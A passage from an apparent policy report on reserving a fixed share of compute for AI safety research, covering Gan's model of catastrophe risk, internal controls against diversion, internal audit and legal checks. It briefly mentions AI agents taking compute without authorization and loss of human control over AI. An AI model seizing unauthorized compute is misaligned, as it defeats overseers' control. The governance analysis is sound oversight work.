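One reason to fix a share is that teams inside a company compete for compute. The Irish Times reported that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused or received too little to test their ideas. The article names image and video teams among those that felt neglected. It does not name safety teams, but those that depend on the same kind of approval face the same risk.

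Another part of the argument is that executives feel the consequences of the two choices unequally. Customers complain within hours when replies are slow. Delaying or dropping a safety experiment gives people little to complain about and may cause no visible harm for a year. If it does contribute to an accident, people outside the company will bear much of the loss. Fortune (2024) reported that a lack of compute had blocked the more ambitious ideas of the team to which OpenAI had pledged 20 percent in 2023.

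Supporters therefore argue that a series of reasonable decisions can leave safety with less than the same executives would have chosen in advance. This is the most debatable premise, and events in late 2026 count partly against it because they show that executives with full discretion sometimes favour safety. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. Anthropic postponed a model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. However, OpenAI acted after a break-in, and both companies were under intense public attention. A fixed share is meant for the months when nothing alarming has happened and a competitor has just released a better model. Amodei has called voluntary commitments insufficient, though mainly because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved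 well.

Supporters of fixing the share in advance assume that it lets developers make the decision at a calmer time and gives outsiders a number they can use to detect a breach. They also have to believe that a somewhat wrong number does less damage than repeated cuts. The main objections are that a fixed share wastes chips, encourages relabelling and gets in the way during emergencies.

#### Wasted capacity

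If the safety teams have no experiments ready, a fixed share could leave expensive chips idle while other teams wait. A case at OpenAI suggests that a developer can reassign chips quickly. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the allocation of chips to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. Allocation to other classes rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total allocation fell by only about 2 percent.

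OpenAI was free to use those chips for anything else, which a strict protected share would not allow. Lending idle chips to jobs that can stop at short notice, until the safety teams recall them, would avoid most of the waste. Safety teams could still waste chips by inventing low-value experiments to use up their quota. Lending should reduce that temptation if the teams know that chips they lend this month will not count against them next year.

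#### Relabelling

A required share gives the company a reason to count more of its existing work as safety work. Suppose the developer with the $2 billion compute bill must spend 7 percent of it on safety and has spent 5 percent. It can pay for another $40 million of safety research, or it can reclassify $40 million of its honesty training as safety at no cost. A higher requirement would increase the amount it could save by reclassifying.

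Honest companies face this problem too. Anthropic told the Bloomberg columnist that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". This may well make models safer, but it leaves auditors without a clear boundary around safety spending. A narrow definition of that spending would be easier to enforce, but it would encourage a company to separate its safety staff from the people who train the models. Supporters of a fixed share have to accept either some of that separation or a percentage that the company can raise by relabeling its spending.

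#### Emergencies

No one choosing a share in January 2026 could have known how much monitoring OpenAI would want in August. That is a good argument against a fixed amount, but a minimum lets the company spend more. A minimum could still do harm if managers treated it as the normal level and refused every request for more on the grounds that they had met it.

A harder conflict arises when a company needs chips for monitoring in an emergency and the easiest ones to take are those used for long-term alignment research. If both activities count towards one safety share, the company can eliminate the research and still meet its target. A separate minimum for research would prevent this but leave less room to respond to emergencies. The company could instead promise specific monitoring, such as monitoring every training run in which a powerful model uses tools, and reserve the percentage for research.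 The compute for monitoring would then grow with the amount of work that needs it.

### Proposed minimums

The best-known proposal for a specific share is much higher than any of the 2026 figures for safety work as a whole. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Those budgets include salaries as well as compute, but not the cost of serving customers. Ethical use can cover much more than preventing loss of control over an AI system. In the example above, a third of the $1.3 billion in research compute would be about $433 million, more than four times what the developer spends on safety, and a third of all its compute would be $667 million.

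Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute is less than a fifth of the proposed level, if the proposal applies to compute as it does to money. A company could narrow the gap by counting more of its ordinary product testing as ethical use, so how broadly it defines ethical use matters as much as the fraction.

The AI Futures Project proposed its minimum shares for customers and transparent safety research in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, published in August 2026. According to Gan, the plan would also limit which models a developer may use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk. Gan's summary gives no percentages for the shares.

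Guaranteeing minimum shares of compute for both customers and safety would limit how much goes into building stronger models. With a safety minimum alone, the company could take the chips for safety from its customers and continue capability research at full speed. If the law guaranteed customers 40 percent and safety 10 percent, to use invented numbers, capability research could never exceed 50 percent. The proposal relies on customers being able to use the compute they receive. It also acknowledges that legitimate safety research can advance capability, so some capability progress could continue inside the safety share.

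### Gan's model of the trade-off

Gan tries to calculate which other use should lose compute when safety gets more. His model covers a single developer during a period of rapid progress, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the developer's stock of compute doubles every six months. In the baseline, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety 5 percent and customers 45 percent throughout. Gan assumed these shares and did not estimate them for any company.

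Each use of compute has diminishing returns. The pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it receives, so halving its share reduces the pace to about 71 percent. Because the stock of compute is growing, this postpones the end of the period by only 4.1 months. Half of the learning about safety takes place without dedicated compute, for example when a company studies the models it has already released. The other half rises with the square root of the safety share. If *s* is that share, the rate of learning relative to the baseline is

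½ + ½ √(*s* / 5%).

Doubling the safety share to 10 percent thus speeds up learning by about a fifth.

In Gan's model, catastrophe means permanent loss of human control over AI. Each month that a powerful AI system is in use adds risk, and so does each step to a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces all later risk by the same proportion. Gan adds up the risk over the whole period to get *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). He took his starting probability of 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

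A regulator in the model then tries to minimize this probability. It may not deprive customers of more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or delay any advance in capability by more than a year. The limit on delay represents a competitor who might otherwise overtake the developer.

#### Who pays for the extra compute

The developer can take compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service during the 18 months but doesn't delay any capability advances. Taking it from research delays those advances by about three days for each percentage point, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each stronger model arrives. In Gan's main calculation, a unit of compute taken from research reduces risk by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers. But taking compute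 from research makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when the research ends.

Whether the extra safety compute should come only from customers' share or also from capability research depends largely on what happens to those chips. If customers can use all of them immediately, their share rises to 95 percent by the end of the period and they lose a lot from any delay, so the extra compute should come from their share alone. If the chips cannot serve customers, they lose little from delay, and capability research should contribute as well. Capability research should start contributing when customers' final share falls below 63.5 percent.

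The answer also depends on how much of its compute the developer already spends on research. When that share is above 64 percent, cutting research causes so little delay that it becomes the better source of extra safety compute, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, so Gan concludes that it should take extra safety compute from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so its research share could be below 64 percent. Rapid growth can also reverse the result within a year, since Anthropic's comparable minimum for 2025 was 62 percent.

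#### From 75 to 51 percent

If safety's added share comes from the customers' share, and the developer keeps the same shares for all 18 months, the regulator's limit allows safety's share to rise from 5 to 14.8 percent while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. The modelled probability of catastrophe then drops from 75 to about 58 percent.

Changing the share over time works better than fixing it, for the same loss to customers. In the best such plan Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent once capability is halfway to its endpoint. This gives early findings longer to take effect, and customers lose less because they give up compute while the developer has fewer chips and weaker models. The plan reduces the probability to 51 percent. Also allowing cuts in capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point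 for the same customer loss, but by much more if customers can bear a larger one.

| Assumed probability at full speed | With a constant 14.8% for safety | With most safety compute early |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | 51% |
| 25% | 16% | 14% |
| 10% | 6% | 5% |

The plan with early safety work cuts the total *H* by almost half in every row. In the model, the fall from 75 to 51 percent is therefore the same proportional reduction in danger as the fall from 10 to 5 percent, though it is much larger in percentage points. The model provides no evidence about which row is closest to reality.

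The size of the reduction also depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be. Gan set this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, all else equal, the risk at full speed would be about 98 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to about 97 percent. The results therefore depend on assumed risks and on an assumed ability of researchers to reduce them, and Gan presents them as consequences of a scenario, not as estimates. He also discloses that he used Claude, Anthropic's model, to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all the output.

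More important for diversion, the model assumes that the developer has no aims of its own, that the regulator can see how it uses compute, and that every allocation is enforceable. The model can therefore help a regulator choose a share, but it does not cover the case where an executive quietly moves chips to other work.

#### Committing before the answers are known

A regulator that fixes a share now does not know how productive safety research will be. Gan tests how much this matters with 13 versions of the model, which vary the productivity of safety research, how well its findings apply to stronger AI models, and whether danger continues after the period ends, among other things. In each version, he compares one share fixed in advance with the constant share that a fully informed regulator would have picked.

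In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed share raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the informed choice. The difference is small for two reasons. The regulator can calculate in advance what a given share will cost customers, since that cost does not depend on what the safety researchers discover, and the best affordable share is nearly the same whether or not their work is productive. The small difference supports the premise that a somewhat wrong number does limited damage, at least in the cases Gan tried. But in one version where danger continues after the period ends, the probability of catastrophe is still 99 percent even though the fixed share comes within a rounding error of the informed choice.

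Committing to a share early has a larger downside when safety work also speeds up capability research. In these versions, Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute also contributes a fifth of a unit to capability research. Better models then arrive sooner, so customers lose less than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would use that margin to raise the safety share, while one that had already fixed the share would not. At the 11.5 percent limit, the difference is as much as 5.9 percentage points.

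Mixed work therefore makes a fixed share harder to count and makes errors in setting it more harmful. A regulator could fix a share only for work with little effect on capability and set a date to review the rest. The results on timing also suggest that a fixed commitment need not be a constant percentage. The regulator could commit now to a schedule that gives safety a third of compute at first and less later, although Gan tested early commitment only for constant shares. Under a schedule, a company could describe a diversion as a planned reduction, so an auditor would need the dates and amounts in writing to tell the two apart.

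## Controls inside the company

A board can commit in writing to reserve chips for safety, but the commitment doesn't affect anyone's work until the company configures its scheduler to apply it. Six controls can link the commitment to the scheduler. Companies have long used similar controls to stop an employee from paying out money or changing a computer system alone.

### An illustration: 2,000 chips for three weeks

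In a hypothetical case, a developer's board has a policy of reserving 10,000 chips for safety research. A large training run falls behind schedule, and the executive in charge of it asks to use 2,000 of the reserved chips for three weeks. The loan would take 1,008,000 chip-hours from the safety teams, a fifth of their compute for that period.

A reserved quota guarantees a team a minimum number of chips instead of setting a maximum. For example, the scheduler might hold 10,000 chips for jobs that carry the safety teams' account code and lend out idle ones only until a safety job arrives. Borrowed chips are of little use to a large training run, which may halt if it loses some of them. The reservation therefore stops an executive's team from getting the chips just by submitting more work. But an administrator could still cut the reservation to 8,000 chips, and a large developer needs several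 people with that power to keep its machines running. A manager could also replace the reserved chips with the same number of older ones, unless the reservation specifies the chip type.

To keep administrators from acting alone, the company can require one person to request a change, a second to approve it and a third to enter it. The approver should gain nothing from the training run. A capacity manager who reports to the training executive is a poor choice, because he would have to refuse his own boss. The head of safety knows what the experiments are worth, but she may report to a chief executive who wants the run finished.

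A second approval makes it harder to get a change through by pressuring one person, but requiring it for every change would slow everyone down. The company therefore sets a threshold, say 250,000 chip-hours. The executive's request is about four times that size, so the finance chief must sign as well. However, the executive could avoid the second signature by splitting the request. Taking 2,000 chips for five days uses only 240,000 chip-hours, and five consecutive requests would cover the full three weeks. The company can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total of all cuts in a quarter. It also needs an emergency procedure, since a monitoring team that needs chips at night can't wait for two signatures. If that procedure only allows moves towards safety work, nobody can use it for a late training run.

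The company also needs a record that nobody can rewrite. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry carries a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so altering an old entry makes the later hashes wrong. An administrator with full control of the log could recalculate all of them, so someone outside the compute team should keep a copy of the latest hash. The log is useful here mainly because it establishes the order of events. If the required consent came after the edit that reassigned the chips, the company diverted them. But the log can't prevent that edit or show whether the reason recorded for it is true.

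Reconciliation compares planned compute use with actual use. The safety teams' full reservation is 1,680,000 chip-hours a week. During the loan they would get 1,344,000, and finance would look for an approval covering the missing 336,000. If there is none, the company finds out within about a week. The same comparison shows in the fourth week whether the executive has returned the chips. A quarterly comparison would be much weaker, because the whole loan is less than 5 percent of the safety teams' chip-hours for the quarter and could be mistaken for downtime. Finance should also record how long safety jobs waited, since low use may only mean that the teams had nothing to run. Reconciliation doesn't catch relabelled work unless an engineer checks what a sample of the jobs actually does.

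Finally, the policy can require management to submit large cuts to the board before they take effect, such as any cut of more than 10 percent or longer than a week. A board that meets four times a year might not discuss a request until after the cut was due to end, so the policy should name a director who can answer within two days. Management will probably describe the effects of delaying a model in detail but give the effects on safety research only a line, so the head of safety should be able to attach her own account.

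The request could also go to an internal deployment oversight board, a proposed committee that would decide how a developer may use its own models before release. This committee could meet more often than the directors and would know which decisions were waiting for the safety teams' results. But if all its members were employees, the chief executive would have as much influence over them as over the other approvers.

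| Control | What it records about the request | Who can still say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved quota | The training job and how long it waited for chips | Any administrator who can edit the reservation |
| Separate requester and approver | The executive's reason and the approver's name | The approver |
| Two-person approval | Both decisions and the total of that quarter's cuts | The two approvers together |
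| Unalterable log | The time of the request, each approval and the edit | The same people as before, since a log blocks nothing |
| Reconciliation | A weekly shortfall of 336,000 chip-hours | Nobody in advance, though a reviewer may accept a poor excuse later |
| Escalation to the board | Management's case, the head of safety's account and the reply | The named director or the full board |

A chief executive determined to help the training run can still persuade or replace the approvers, but that takes longer than telling one administrator to change a number, and more people find out. These controls also assume that AI agents cannot take compute without authorization.

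### The case for internal audit

Controls can fail without anyone noticing, so someone has to test them. In many companies this is the job of internal audit, a unit that reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. Internal auditors would check that the number in the scheduler matches the board's policy and that the approvers had a real chance to refuse, but they would not decide whether the training run gets its chips.

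Schuett argued for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), when public information suggested that none of the leading developers had it. His main argument is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett relies on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the teams that build and sell products and manage their own risks. The second is specialists who support and challenge those teams, and the third is internal audit. The head of audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of a risk.

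In the illustration, finance might report that the safety teams received every chip-hour they were due. An auditor might then find that a fifth of the jobs under the teams' account code were filters for the company's chatbot. The directors would then know that the reported figure was accurate but included work they had not thought it covered.

Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. The people who told Fortune that OpenAI's superalignment team never got its promised compute said they feared for their jobs. A contact outside the management chain might have taken their complaint to the board while the team still existed.

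Schuett acknowledges that auditors cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors could have found flaws that added weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, since a rushed release can be expensive. Few candidates know both AI and auditing, and that shortage is harder to fix.

### Scope and staffing

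Developers that accept the case for internal audit still have to decide what the auditors examine, who employs them and what they may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options and divides the possible subjects of an audit into three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | Main advantage | Main drawback |
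|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them | The most direct evidence of danger | Findings date quickly, cost most and can delay releases |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override and when the board hears | Cheap, and findings stay valid for longer | Can lose touch with what the machines do |

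A reservation of chips needs to be audited at both the system and governance levels. Gomez and colleagues use Equifax, the American credit-reporting company hacked in 2017, to illustrate the danger of auditing governance alone. Equifax had written risk registers and incident procedures but had left known weaknesses unpatched. A governance audit of the AI developer in the illustration might likewise find a properly signed policy reserving 10,000 chips but miss that the scheduler was set to reserve 8,000. Auditors who looked only at the scheduler would see the lower number but not whether anyone had the authority to approve it.

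The auditors can be employees, outsiders or both. Employees know the systems, can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and work within the company's own security. Outsiders may look more independent and can start sooner, but the company has to share more secrets with them, and they may not know how its teams really work. In a combined arrangement, which auditors call co-sourcing, an employee heads the unit and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Gomez and colleagues consider this the best balance, although it takes more coordination and can make it unclear who is responsible for a finding.

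A company can also change the arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, went from a fully outsourced unit in 2018 to a shared one and then to a largely in-house one by 2024.

There is a strong case for including employees on the audit team for compute, since an outsider could spend weeks learning how one company's scheduler works. The people who know the scheduler best are probably those who built it, but they should not audit their own work. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before technical staff audit controls they helped design.

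Whoever does the audits, the head of audit proposes a plan and the board approves it. The directors can add the chip reservation to the plan even if management would prefer another subject. If they do not think to add it, the auditors will not report on it.

### Access and timing

Auditors can verify only what they have access to. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, from least to most sensitive. Structural information covers policies and organisation charts, and procedural information describes how staff should carry out the policies. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff actually do. Technical information includes logs, code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Giving auditors full access carries a serious risk, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

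An audit of the chip reservation mostly avoids that problem. The auditors need the board's policy, the approvals and the scheduler's logs, but not the weights. To detect relabelling, they also have to see what the jobs do. The company could let them inspect a sample in a secure room, for a limited time and with their activity recorded. If it refuses, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only "limited assurance", which is weaker than the usual "reasonable assurance".

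The company also has to keep the records until auditors can review them. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which the company had deleted important incident data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated. If a company deletes scheduler logs after 30 days, they would be gone before most annual audits.

Timing is a bigger obstacle for short loans. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so the report would arrive after the executive in the illustration was due to return the chips. In continuous auditing, software tests controls all the time and could alert the auditors on the day the reservation fell to 8,000. Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing best suited to system-level controls, but it is expensive to set up and the software needs checking. Auditors could still use the annual audit to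 find out whether such loans had become routine.

### Auditors who depend on management

Internal auditors are paid by the company and need its managers' cooperation every day, so it is reasonable to doubt that they would tell the board if the chief executive took chips from the safety teams. Schuett accepts much of this objection, writing that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors and that every audit unit has to keep working to stay independent.

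A board can remove the most direct pressure on the head of audit by deciding that person's appointment, pay and dismissal itself. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors should be organisationally separate from product and safety teams, and that their rewards should not depend on developing or releasing models. This last condition is hard to meet at a developer that pays its staff partly in shares, because a finding that delays a model could lower the value of the auditors' own shares.

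An auditor's dependence on management also matters more for some subjects than for others. Whether a model is safe enough to release is a matter of judgment, so a nervous auditor can soften the wording. The auditor has much less room to soften a finding that 8,000 chips were reserved when the policy requires 10,000. Managers would have more success steering auditors away from the scheduler altogether, or persuading them to count mixed work as safety research.

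Schuett recommends using outside auditors to supplement internal controls. These auditors also depend on management if management selects and pays them, and Gomez and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when an audit firm also sells the company consulting or software. Embedded evaluators and audits required by law could reduce that dependence, but they are not part of the company's internal controls.

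Even auditors who don't fear management need directors who will act on their findings. Schuett discusses Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in 2023, reportedly because some directors felt he had withheld information and even lied to them. Directors who had removed him then had to resign. Schuett says it is hard to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed. Better evidence might have strengthened the directors' public case, but it would not have changed the opposition they faced inside the company. These limits are a good reason to protect auditors and expect less of them, but without auditors, directors would depend even more on management.

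### What developers have put in writing

Few developers have publicly committed to these controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. These frameworks are policies for managing catastrophic risks. The paper used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention the practice, and 100 percent means it meets the highest standard. One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

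The median score for governance was 20 percent. A company that adopted the best provision in the twelve frameworks for each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, so developers could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another. Two of the criteria matter most for a protected share.

| Company | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less |
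| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | 25% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% | 10% or less |
| OpenAI, Naver (South Korea) | 0% | 90% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Nvidia | 0% | 10% or less |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 percent on a board risk committee. Each control is much weaker without the other, but no company did well on both. On paper, OpenAI's board has a committee that can reverse management's decisions but no internal auditors to tell it when management's account is wrong. Microsoft's framework provides for independent internal audit but shows little sign of a board committee to act on the findings.

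The scores measure documents, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and Nvidia probably have internal auditors whose role in AI safety their frameworks don't mention. But Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The assessment also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. SaferAI, which produced the assessment, had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

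The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks as a whole, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The index doesn't grade audit separately, but it found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had given Anthropic 25 percent for internal audit and had given OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI zero. The method has changed, so the two years can't be compared exactly, but there is little sign of progress.

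Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review about once a year, a commitment Stelling and colleagues had already found in the 2025 version. The reviewer will check whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, not whether the results were good. That limit is a weakness when judging whether a model is dangerous. It would matter less for a chip reservation, because a missing approval is a procedural failure, but the policy would first have to include such a reservation.

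The index also shows who is responsible for safety resources at two of the companies. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" for carrying out the policy. Meta's Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director responsible for risk has enough staff, money and compute. An auditor can check a reservation of 10,000 chips against the scheduler's settings, but has no comparable way to check whether resources are "sufficient". Meta's Chief AI Officer also has authority over both the release of models and the resources for assessing them, a combination that separating requesters from approvers is meant to prevent.

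At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. If the same rule applied to chips, a safety committee could refuse the late training run even when the chief executive supported it. Many companies would resist giving employees a veto over their chief executive. A milder rule would let the chief executive override the committee, but only with a written reason that the directors received before the company reassigned the chips.

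## Legal checks before a decision is made

A chief executive can explain an override in writing only if someone has told him which rule it would break. A prior legality check identifies that rule by comparing the decision with the law, the charter, contracts and published policies before the decision takes effect. For the late training run, a reviewer would see that the loan would reduce the reserved chips from 10,000 to 8,000 and ask whether the board had consented.

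A safety assessment considers danger, but a legality reviewer checks only whether the policy permits the loan and doesn't need to know what the interrupted experiments were for. If the board lowered the minimum to 8,000 last month, the loan is permitted; if the board has not agreed, the loan breaches the policy. This is true whether the experiments were worthless or would have exposed a serious flaw in the next model. Keeping the two questions separate lets a lawyer answer quickly, without a risk estimate that the executive could dispute. They can't be separated when the rule itself requires a judgment about safety, as Anthropic's requirement of "sufficient resources" does.

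### Four choices in designing a check

A company that wants a legal check first has to decide which rules the reviewer applies. A reviewer who considers only statutes would approve almost any cut in safety compute unless a legislature had set a minimum. If the reviewer also considers company policies and public pledges, the check covers the promises that developers more often make, including some that no court would enforce.

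The reviewer could be a company lawyer, a committee of employees, an outside law firm or a public official. Company lawyers know the business and can answer within hours, but they work for the managers whose decisions they review.

The company must also choose what triggers the check. Reviewing only large cuts keeps the workload small but would miss a failure to deliver promised chips, which a review of each quarterly compute budget would catch. The company could also let employees ask for a ruling before they carry out a doubtful decision.

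A legal finding can be advisory, or it can delay or block a decision. Management can ignore an advisory finding and proceed at once. A delaying finding holds the decision until someone with authority responds, and a blocking finding stops it, as a regulator could under proposals to license training runs. Whether the chips stay where they are during the review matters just as much, because if they move on the first day, a three-week loan could end before the lawyers finish.

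### A framework for government contracts

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, published in 2026 by a former Google DeepMind researcher, gives a detailed design for a check that delays a decision but does not block it. It covers sales of AI to public bodies that can investigate, detain or use force against people. Contracts must meet two standards: a human must exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force, and nobody may use the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless those people are already specific subjects of investigation.

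The chief scientist would appoint seven senior employees to review the contracts. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work on defence or public-sector sales, and one from a field such as law or ethics. The two from sales-related teams would have to withdraw from reviews of their own teams' deals.

A contract that might breach either standard goes to the reviewers before the company signs it. They have ten business days from receiving complete documents and can extend that by up to ten more with a written hold. If they issue neither a hold nor an adverse finding in time, the company may sign. Other contracts take effect immediately, and the reviewers look at them within 15 business days.

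If the reviewers find that a contract breaches a standard, the contract has to wait until the chief scientist or the chief executive either begins to correct the problem or explains in writing why the company will proceed anyway. Nobody else can override the finding. If the disagreement continues, six of the seven reviewers, or five if the case concerns the use of force, can refer it to a board committee, which doesn't have to act. The researcher expected opposition inside the company and included the referral step partly to have something to concede in negotiations.

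Most of the pressure on management would come from the staff. A yearly report would tell employees who work on the relevant AI how many times leaders had overridden a finding, how senior the decision-maker was, and whether the reviewers still disagreed. Between reports, employees could ask for the status of any project they were assigned to. If they learned that leaders had overridden a finding, the company could not require them to keep working on that project.

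Because management could still try to weaken the reviewing body, the framework requires 30 days' notice to the AI staff before any change to the body's mandate. A notice of dissolving the body must disclose unresolved findings. Cutting the body's budget below the starting level or leaving a vacancy open for 30 days also requires notice. The reviewers can block only changes to the monitoring tools that detect breaches of the two standards.

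All of this remains a proposal. According to the researcher, no major cloud provider had adopted a comparable framework, so there is no record of how often leaders override findings or whether employees care.

### From contracts to compute

The researcher wrote these rules for contracts, and they don't cover how a company divides its own chips. Some would transfer easily. For example, a developer could require a written explanation before a cut takes effect and give only two named people the power to override. Reviewers would also have a simpler job, because a reservation of 10,000 chips is much easier to check than "appropriate human control".

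The trigger for the legal check would need more work, because an administrator can edit a quota in seconds, without the signature that puts a contract into effect. The scheduler would have to reject any edit that took the safety reservation below 10,000 chips unless the administrator attached a favourable finding or a written override.

The time limits are too long for short loans. Ten business days is two weeks, during which the safety teams would keep 672,000 chip-hours that the training executive wanted. With the extension, the review could last four weeks, longer than the loan itself. Reviewers with no formal power to refuse could then defeat the request by waiting, and the executive could fairly complain. Comparing a request with a policy should take hours, so two business days would probably be enough. The company would also have to decide what happens if the reviewers miss the deadline.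 Letting the cut proceed, as happens with contracts under the framework, would encourage managers to submit requests when the reviewers were busy.

The chief scientist's role is a more serious problem because, although he may have little personal stake in a government sale, he may be in charge of the training run that needs the chips. He would then appoint the reviewers, receive their finding and decide whether to override it. It would be better for directors with no part in running the company to appoint the reviewers of compute.

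A count of overrides would also be less informative about compute than about contracts, because the loan of 1,008,000 chip-hours and a loan a hundredth of that size would each count as one. The report should therefore give the number of chip-hours. It should appear at least every quarter, because staff might otherwise not learn of a January loan until the following winter.

Management could avoid needing an override by first persuading the board to lower the minimum, since reviewers applying the current policy would then find nothing wrong. The researcher prevented this for the two contract standards by allowing the company to retire one only after Congress passes a law at least as strong, and only if the chief scientist and five reviewers agree that Congress has done so. A compute minimum will need adjusting more often than a rule about the use of force, so a 30-day delay before any reduction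 would suit it better.

### Privilege and disclosure

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, from court proceedings. The framework includes a representative of the company's general counsel, its chief lawyer, in all the reviewers' deliberations. The researcher argues that this would make the findings and the leaders' replies privileged, so a plaintiff could not obtain them, but the company could release them to show it had been careful.

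That claim is probably too broad. A lawyer's presence does not make every discussion legal advice. Privilege in American courts protects communications but not the facts they describe, so a plaintiff could still seek the scheduler's log. A company that releases only the findings that help its case may have to hand over other findings on the same subject.

Even where privilege holds, it conflicts with the purpose of the yearly report. Reviewers are more likely to write frankly if what they write is confidential, and managers may refuse to accept a reviewing body if its criticisms could appear in a lawsuit. But only the general counsel can waive the privilege, so a close colleague of the person who made an override controls the record of it. Employees might learn that leaders had overridden three findings without learning whether the breaches were trivial.

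A developer could keep the facts about a compute cut separate from the legal advice on it. The date, the rule, the number of chip-hours and the name of the person who approved the cut reveal nothing about what a lawyer advised. The company might not want competitors to see this information, but could still share it with directors and auditors while keeping the legal analysis confidential.

### Checks on public spending

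Governments have more experience of stopping officials from spending money on the wrong purpose. In American federal agencies, a certifying official confirms that a payment is lawful before the money goes out. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes the official responsible for repaying a payment that the law prohibits. Before certifying, an official in doubt can request a decision from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Code's *Requests for decisions of the Comptroller General* also lets disbursing officials and agency heads request decisions. The Comptroller General must answer, except on some subjects that Congress has transferred to the executive branch.

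The right to ask the Comptroller General for an advance decision makes a certifying officer less dependent on the agency's own lawyers. In GAO's *Responsibilities and Liabilities of Certifying Officers* (1975), the Comptroller General decided that the conclusions of an agency's general counsel do not bind a certifying officer. Only following an advance decision fully protects the officer. An officer who pays without asking may still get relief, for example if the official records were wrong and a diligent person could not have known. But an officer who had doubts and did not raise them will find it hard to claim good faith.

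A developer could give the administrator who edits the safety reservation a similar right to consult a lawyer outside the company. Private companies have no Comptroller General, so the independent directors would have to choose the lawyer. It would not be sensible to make the administrator pay for a mistake, since the three-week loan would cost about $2 million at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour. The developer could instead discipline an administrator who entered a doubtful cut without asking the lawyer, and protect one who asked.

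The British procedure relies on publicity instead of personal liability. Each government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for its spending. The 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for a spending proposal: regularity (roughly, legal authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails one of them and the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer must ask the minister for a written direction. The officer then carries out the direction "without further ado" and promptly sends the papers to the Treasury, the national auditor and two parliamentary committees. A 2026 edition has since replaced the 2025 one, and the government's *Ministerial Directions* collection describes the same basic procedure.

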